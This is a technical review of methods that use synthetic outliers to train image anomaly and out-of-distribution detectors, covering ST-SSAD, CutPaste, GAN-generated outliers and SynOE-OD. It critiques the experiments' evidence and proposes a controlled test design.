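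One response is to search automatically for synthetic outliers that match the real novelty. DSV (2023), by some of the same researchers, trains a detector for each candidate combination of transformation settings, then compares the detectors using a validation loss that needs no labels. They tested this first attempt at the problem on 21 tasks. The number of detectors grows quickly with the number of settings, since three settings with five possible values each would require 125 detectors.

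ST-SSAD, introduced by Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2025), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, adjusts the transformation while training a single detector. It needs normal training images and a separate unlabelled set that contains both normal images and anomalies. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Transform the normal images with the current settings, and update the detector to separate the transformed copies from the originals.
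2. Compute feature vectors for the normal images, the transformed copies and the unlabelled images. Rescale all the vectors together, then change the settings to lower the validation loss.

The validation loss is the average over unlabelled images of

½ · ( ‖z − m‖ + ‖z − m′‖ )

where z is the image's rescaled feature vector, m is the mean vector of the normal training images and m′ is the mean vector of the transformed copies. The aim is to make the normal images and transformed copies together resemble the unlabelled set. The normal images in that set already match the training data, so any remaining difference should come from the anomalies.

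Suppose each feature vector is a single number, normal images are at 0, and half of the unlabelled images are anomalies at 4. If there are as many transformed copies as normal images, and as many unlabelled images as both together, the loss is 1.21 with the copies at 2, 1.00 with them at 4 and 1.21 with them at 8. Small steps that lower the loss therefore move copies that start at 2 or 8 towards the anomalies, but they move copies that start below about 1.3 towards 0, where they would be identical to normal images. ST-SSAD tries four starting points and keeps the one whose final novelty scores vary most across the unlabelled set.

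This works only if the settings change the image smoothly. For defects, Yoo and colleagues designed CutDiff, which darkens a soft-edged patch of adjustable size, shape and angle. For new classes, they rotated the image by an adjustable angle.

### How well does the tuning work?

The 41 test tasks were 23 kinds of defect in cables, carpets, grids and tiles, and 18 pairs of house-number digits. On the digit pairs, ST-SSAD's AUROC averaged 80.6%, compared with 71.4% for a detector that used a new random rotation in each pass through the data. ST-SSAD did better on 16 of the 18 pairs.

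The results on defects were less clear. ST-SSAD had an average AUROC of 72.2%, compared with 68.4% for CutDiff with random settings, and scored higher on 13 of the 23 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level. On carpets contaminated with metal, ST-SSAD had an AUROC of only 7.6%, which means it nearly always scored the damaged carpets as more normal than intact ones.

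The comparison detectors also seem weak. CutPaste with random settings averaged 60.2% on these tasks, while Li and colleagues reported 90.9% for pasted rectangles over all 15 MVTec categories. The tests covered different selections of products and defects, but the gap is large enough that it is unclear whether tuning would improve a strong detector.

ST-SSAD adapted to different defects. Using the same normal photographs of cables, it learned differently shaped patches for three kinds of damage. But it can only adjust the transformation it has been given, and someone still had to choose patches for defects and rotation for digits. For instance, CutDiff can only darken an image, so it can't imitate oil stains on tiles, which are brighter than their surroundings.

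Both DSV and ST-SSAD depend on unlabelled data that contain the anomalies they are meant to find. They suit a factory that has unsorted photographs, some of which show the new defect, but don't help when a detector has to be ready before the first example arrives. In each ST-SSAD test, the unlabelled images contained the kind of anomaly used in the final test, so the results don't measure performance on unforeseen novelty.

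Rare anomalies could also be difficult to use. Yoo and colleagues report that ST-SSAD still works when the proportion of anomalies in the unlabelled set differs from the proportion of transformed images in training. But if only 1% of the unlabelled images in the example above were anomalies, the loss would be lower with the transformed copies at 2, halfway to the anomalies, than at 4, where they match them (1.13 versus 1.15). This calculation can't predict how ST-SSAD would behave with rare anomalies, because a real detector's features also change during training, but it shows that minimising the loss doesn't by itself guarantee a match.

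## Tests on kinds of novelty absent from training

A detector trained without examples of the real novelty must generalize from one kind of outlier to others. Several experiments test this by training on one kind and testing on another.

### Noise and photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues found that training a classifier on noisy copies of the training images did not help it detect other kinds of novelty, but training it on web photographs helped it detect noise. The table shows the share of known images that a classifier wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD images.

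| Known images | OOD test images | No outliers | Web photographs as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels set at random to one of two extremes | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial blobs | 16.2% | 0.6% |
| House numbers | Emojis | 11.4% | 0.3% |
| House numbers | Letters from street signs | 6.4% | 0.1% |

Training outliers therefore don't have to resemble the novelty, but they probably have to be varied, because a network can reject every noisy copy with one simple rule. Without outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier's area under the precision-recall curve was 59.2%. Using ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers raised it to 78.5% and thirty classes to 85.1%, but adding more classes hardly helped. Using web photographs as outliers gave 90.5%.

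On CIFAR-100, the GAN outliers of Lee and colleagues raised AUROC from 67.2% to 69.3%, a similarly small gain to that on CIFAR-10. Further training on web photographs raised it to 77.9%. This second gain came on top of the training on GAN images, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

### Learning the traces instead of the content

One possible reason synthetic outliers transfer poorly is that the network learns to detect the generator's artifacts. Suppose 99.9% of a generator's outliers contain a faint texture that only 0.1% of real hound photographs have. A network that uses only this texture already gives a typical outlier a 0.001 probability of being in-distribution.

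An outlier's gradient under the binary loss shrinks in proportion to this probability. When the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the gradient becomes 500 times smaller, so the outliers do much less to help the network learn other features, such as the shape of a hound's ears.

The texture harms the ranking of real photographs indirectly, through the features that the network never learns. Pictures of a beagle and a bloodhound from the same camera both lack the texture, so its absence affects both scores in the same way and doesn't directly change their ranking.

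To measure this effect, researchers need to change the traces while keeping the content fixed. Doorenbos and colleagues came close by changing only how Dream-OOD's images were resized.

Li and colleagues ran a related test on industrial defects. They covered a rectangle in each normal photograph and changed what filled it.

| Fill | AUROC on MVTec |
|---|---|
| Grey | 71.3% |
| Average pixel value | 73.9% |
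| Random colour | 76.1% |
| The original content with altered colours | 77.8% |
| A piece of the same photograph | 90.9% |

The fill of the thin strips mattered most for screws. Training on strips of random colour gave an AUROC of 11.3%, and training on strips cut from the photograph gave 83.7%. For carpets, the two fills gave similar AUROCs (92.7% and 94.6%, respectively).

These results fit the shortcut explanation, since a flat patch is easy to spot by its colour. They don't prove it, because the fill changes both how obvious the patch is and how much it looks like a real defect. Li and colleagues first write that the network doesn't learn the shortcut for flat rectangles, but later write that it may have learned one.

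### New shapes and new kinds of novelty

Li and colleagues also tested CutPaste on shapes that were not used to train it. They filled digits, squares, ellipses and hearts with random colours or pieces of natural images and pasted them onto normal photographs. The comparison detector was trained on plain grey rectangles.

| Pasted shape | Trained on grey rectangles | Trained with CutPaste |
|---|---|---|
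| Digit, random colour | 52.3% | 96.1% |
| Square, random colour | 90.6% | 98.4% |
| Ellipse, random colour | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| Heart, random colour | 87.5% | 97.9% |
| Square, natural image | 86.4% | 99.3% |
| Ellipse, natural image | 84.0% | 99.2% |
| Heart, natural image | 80.7% | 99.0% |
| Average | 81.5% | 98.3% |

CutPaste worked well on new outlines and fills. But every test image is a normal photograph with something pasted onto it, so the training and test outliers are made in the same general way. The detector trained on grey rectangles did little better than guessing on digits, so even this transfer isn't guaranteed.

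Another of their experiments compares kinds of novelty by using the same training tasks on industrial defects and on CIFAR-10, where one class counts as normal and the other nine as novel.

| Training task | Defects | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a grey rectangle | 71.3% | 60.2% |
| Detect a pasted rectangle | 90.9% | 69.4% |
| Predict the rotation | 73.1% | 91.3% |

CutPaste is far better than rotation at detecting defects but far worse at detecting new classes. Someone who tested only one kind of novelty would therefore have chosen the wrong method for the other. The normal images also differ between the two tests, so we can't tell from the table how much of the reversal comes from the kind of novelty.

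### Jumbled images that help with real photographs

The clearest evidence for transfer from synthetic to real novelty comes from a paper about test sets. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a GAN to produce images that look like the training data but belong to none of its classes. Its generator lowers

GAN loss + a · LPIPS(x, G(z)) − b · MI(G(z))

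where a and b are weights. LPIPS measures how different a generated image looks from a training image x, by comparing their features in a pretrained network. MI, the mutual information, measures how much several classifiers disagree about the image:

MI = entropy of their average prediction − average entropy of their predictions

Suppose one classifier gives an image a 100% probability of showing a bloodhound and another gives it a 100% probability of showing a basset. Their average prediction is 50% for each breed, with an entropy of 0.69, while each individual prediction has an entropy of zero, so MI is 0.69. If both classifiers had given each breed 50%, MI would be zero. The GAN is therefore used to find images on which classifiers disagree, rather than images that are merely ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues then discarded images with very low or very high MI.

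The ImageNet versions look like patches of a known class assembled in a strange order, much like the scrambled hounds earlier. For CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues used the generated images as outliers with the uniform-label loss and compared them with two collections of real images. The table gives AUROC for a wide residual network.

| Training outliers | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Generated images |
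|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 80.5% | 81.8% | 62.7% |
| House numbers | – | 83.0% | 82.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | – | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Generated images | 87.2% | 84.3% | 85.6% | – |

On Tiny ImageNet, the generated outliers added 3.8 points, while either real collection added about one. This gain can't come from learning to spot GAN artifacts, because the test photographs contain none. It is also unlikely to come from resemblance between the outliers and the test images, since jumbled patches look little like photographs of whole objects.

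The advantage over real outliers is less impressive because both real collections are narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that CIFAR-10 makes a poor set of outliers for CIFAR-100. Training with web photographs as outliers raised their CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC from 73.1% to 87.9%, though they used a weaker network and different test sets.

The table also gives no variation between runs. A second network, a ResNet-50, gained 4.9 points on Tiny ImageNet, but its starting AUROC there is listed as 79.52%, the same as its classification accuracy, which may be a copying error.

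### Leaving words out of the outlier vocabulary

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* tests transfer by removing whole concepts from training. Its method, SynOE-OD, starts with 90 kinds of object that ChatGPT identified as unusual in a street. Stable Diffusion paints them into traffic photographs, and another model, Grounding DINO, checks each result and draws a box around the object. An object detector then learns all of these objects as one additional class.

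Twenty of the 90 kinds also appear in the real test photographs. The experiment removed these twenty from training and, for comparison, twenty others that appear in no test set. The table gives average precision (AP), which rewards finding unknown objects and drawing accurate boxes around them. The detector DINO-DETR uses only images, while Grounding DINO can also search for objects named in a prompt.

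| Training outliers | DINO-DETR, RoadAnomaly | DINO-DETR, LostAndFound | Grounding DINO, RoadAnomaly | Grounding DINO, LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 5.2% | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| All 90 kinds | 26.0% | 32.0% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Without the 20 in the tests | 25.8% | 30.5% | 28.4% | 25.6% |
| Without 20 others | 25.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 25.1% |

Removing the test concepts lowered DINO-DETR's scores by at most 1.5 points, so it kept nearly all its improvement. For Grounding DINO, removing the other twenty concepts lowered scores slightly more than removing the test concepts did. Including the names of the test objects in the vocabulary therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the gain. On LostAndFound, however, Grounding DINO did slightly worse with either reduced vocabulary than without any fine-tuning.

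The paper attributes the losses mainly to reduced variety, but each removal also cut the number of outliers by about 18%. A separate experiment kept outliers in only 70% of the altered images, without deliberately removing any concepts. This lowered DINO-DETR's AP on LostAndFound by 1.2 points, more than removing the twenty other concepts did. Having fewer outliers could therefore explain the loss from removing those twenty concepts as well as reduced variety does.

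Differences this small may also be noise. SynOE-OD's AP on LostAndFound is 29.8% in one of the paper's tables and 32.0% in another, although the type of detector and the source of training photographs are the same.

The test concepts were also not entirely new to the detectors. DINO-DETR started from weights trained on MS-COCO, which has labels for sheep, and some RoadAnomaly photographs show flocks of sheep. Deleting a word from the vocabulary doesn't remove what the detector learned about the object in pretraining. Some of the remaining 70 kinds, which include animals and household items, may also be closely related to the deleted ones.

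A detector trained only on known objects learns to treat everything else as background, so much of the rise from 5.2% to 32.0% may come from learning to draw boxes around unfamiliar things at all. VOS doesn't train the detector to do this, because it only changes how the detector scores the boxes it already draws. In the SynOE-OD paper's experiments, VOS trained on the same street scenes had an AP of 2.2% on RoadAnomaly and 2.1% on LostAndFound.

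In 1,307 cases, Stable Diffusion failed to follow the prompt and painted another car where it should have replaced one with something else. Leaving these cars in the training data as outliers lowered AP on known cars from 54.7% to 51.0%. This is some evidence that the detector learned at least partly from the content of the outliers. If it had recognised them only by Stable Diffusion's traces, the wrong labels should have done little harm, since the cars in the test photographs are real.

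### Rule-based and generated defects

Kang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images*, compare two ways of making synthetic defects, testing both on the same real defects. The rule-based method blends textures into normal photographs through irregular masks. The generative method uses a pretrained image editor to add damage, such as a scratch or a dent, from a written instruction. A second model then matches points between the original and edited photographs and discards edits with too few matches, which have changed the whole object, or too many, which have changed almost nothing.

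The table gives average AUROC on nine MVTec products.

| Training images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rule-based only | 96.6% |
| Generated only | 87.2% |
| Both together | 96.5% |
| Generated first, then rule-based | 77.4% |
| Rule-based first, then generated | 98.7% |

This doesn't show that rule-based defects are better, because there were only 300 generated images and a much larger but unspecified number of rule-based ones. Kang and colleagues recognise that quantity may explain the low result from training on generated images alone. Training on just 300 rule-based images would have tested this.

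The benefit of combining the two is also smaller than it looks. The nine published results for rule-based training average 97.3%, not 96.6%, which reduces the gain from 2.1 points to 1.4. Screws account for almost half of that gain. Some of it could also come from the extra training, since no version continued training on rule-based images for the same length of time.

The order of training mattered far more than the choice of images. Training on rule-based defects last gave 77.4%, almost 20 points below training on them alone. Kang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting and to a second stage too short for so many images. If they are right, the comparison reflects the training schedule as much as the outliers. The instructions also describe likely kinds of damage, so the generated defects do not test detection of unforeseen novelty.

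Combining sources can still make sense. Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, start with a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Their detector redraws the scene from those labels and compares the result with the original photograph. The labelling network may mistake an unknown object for one known class, divide it among several classes, or merge it into the road.

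An earlier method had trained the comparison by giving known objects the wrong label, which imitates only the first of these mistakes. Di Biase and colleagues added objects outside the dataset's labelled classes, because these can produce all three mistakes. The drawback is that their detector trains on real anomalies as well as synthetic ones.

### Can stand-in outliers predict real results?

A researcher who trains on several kinds of outlier must still choose between the resulting detectors, ideally without using the novelty reserved for the final test. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) tried to do this by using the OpenOOD training outliers as stand-ins for that novelty. They combined 28 existing novelty scores in various ways and chose promising combinations by their AUROC on these outliers.

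They plotted AUROC on the stand-ins against AUROC on the test sets and took the pattern as a sign that combinations doing well on one also do well on the other. A rough estimate from their published results is that choosing combinations with stand-ins instead of images from the test collections lowered AUROC by an average of 0.2 points on near-OOD tests and 1.7 points on far-OOD tests. These averages cover four ways of combining scores, three search strategies and three ID datasets.

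The far-OOD loss was largest on ImageNet-200, at 2.4 points. There, all twelve combinations chosen with images from the test collections beat the best single score, but only three of those chosen with stand-ins did. The stand-ins are photographs of ordinary object classes, like most of the near-OOD images, so here too results carried over best to similar data.

These estimates probably understate the loss, because the stand-ins only produced a shortlist, and Novello and colleagues used real OOD validation images to choose the final combination from it. They also tested scores for ordinary networks, not detectors trained on outliers, so the result may not apply to choosing between synthesis methods.

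Mukhoti and colleagues make a stronger claim for generated outliers as stand-ins for real ones. They tested four vision transformers on their generated ImageNet outliers and on ImageNet-O, a set of real photographs from outside ImageNet's classes. The generated images were harder to detect, with AUROCs of 77.0% to 84.7% compared with 84.9% to 91.4% on ImageNet-O, but the transformers ranked in the same order on both sets.

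Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that researchers might not need a separate OOD set to evaluate detectors. But the four models are versions of one architecture, and a generally better version would probably do best on both tests. The result doesn't show whether researchers could use generated images to choose between a detector trained on blends and one trained on rotations.

### A test that would separate the explanations

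Training on synthetic outliers might improve detection for several reasons, and most published experiments can't separate these reasons. A better experiment would train a separate copy of the same network on outliers from each family of synthesis methods, then test every copy on every kind of novelty. The results would form a matrix with a row for each kind of training outlier and a column for each kind of test novelty.

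The normal data would have to allow several kinds of novelty. For example, a detector trained on one type of screw could be tested on an unseen type, a scratched screw, a screw made of the wrong material and artificial outliers from each synthesis family. This would vary the novelty while keeping the normal images the same, whereas the comparison between MVTec and CIFAR-10 changes both.

The possible explanations predict different results.

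| Source of the gain | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The training outliers resemble the test novelty | Large gains where the two match and small gains elsewhere |
| Artifact shortcut | High scores on outliers from the same generator, little gain on real novelty, and rejection of regenerated normal images |
| Extra training | A similar gain from training equally long on normal images |
| A better boundary around the normal data | Gains on most kinds of real novelty, including kinds that no training outlier imitates |

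Yoo and colleagues' results with artificial anomalies fit the first row of the table, but the matrix needs real novelty as well.

Testing the shortcut prediction requires a control in which normal images pass through the same generator as the synthetic outliers. An image model could add a little noise to each photograph of a screw and then remove it, leaving the screw recognisable. One version of the detector would train with only the original photographs as normal examples, and another would also include the regenerated ones as normal. If the second version detected real novelty better, traces left by the generator had probably impaired the first. People would have to check that the regenerated screws still looked normal, because the generator can introduce defects.

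Researchers would also choose all settings and stopping points for each kind of real novelty without using any examples of it. They could use normal images and other kinds of outlier instead, though Novello and colleagues' results suggest that this might lower performance by a few points. Every row would need the same number of outliers and training steps, which would remove the doubt about quantity in Kang and colleagues' comparison. The detector would start from random weights, and the generator's training data would exclude the test novelty.

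The compute required would be manageable on small images. Seven kinds of training outlier with five random seeds each would take 35 training runs, plus a few more for the controls, and each trained detector could be used in every test.

Recent papers have run parts of this design. Kang and colleagues compared two synthesis families, but on only one kind of novelty and with unequal numbers of images. SynOE-OD compared removing the test concepts from its vocabulary with removing the same number of other concepts, but it used only one synthesis family and started from pretrained detectors.

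SynOE-OD also produced images that could have served as the shortcut control. Stable Diffusion painted 1,307 cars by mistake, which were known objects with the generator's traces, but the method replaced them with the original pixels before training. Keeping these cars and labelling them as cars would have made it harder for the detector to use those traces as a sign of novelty.
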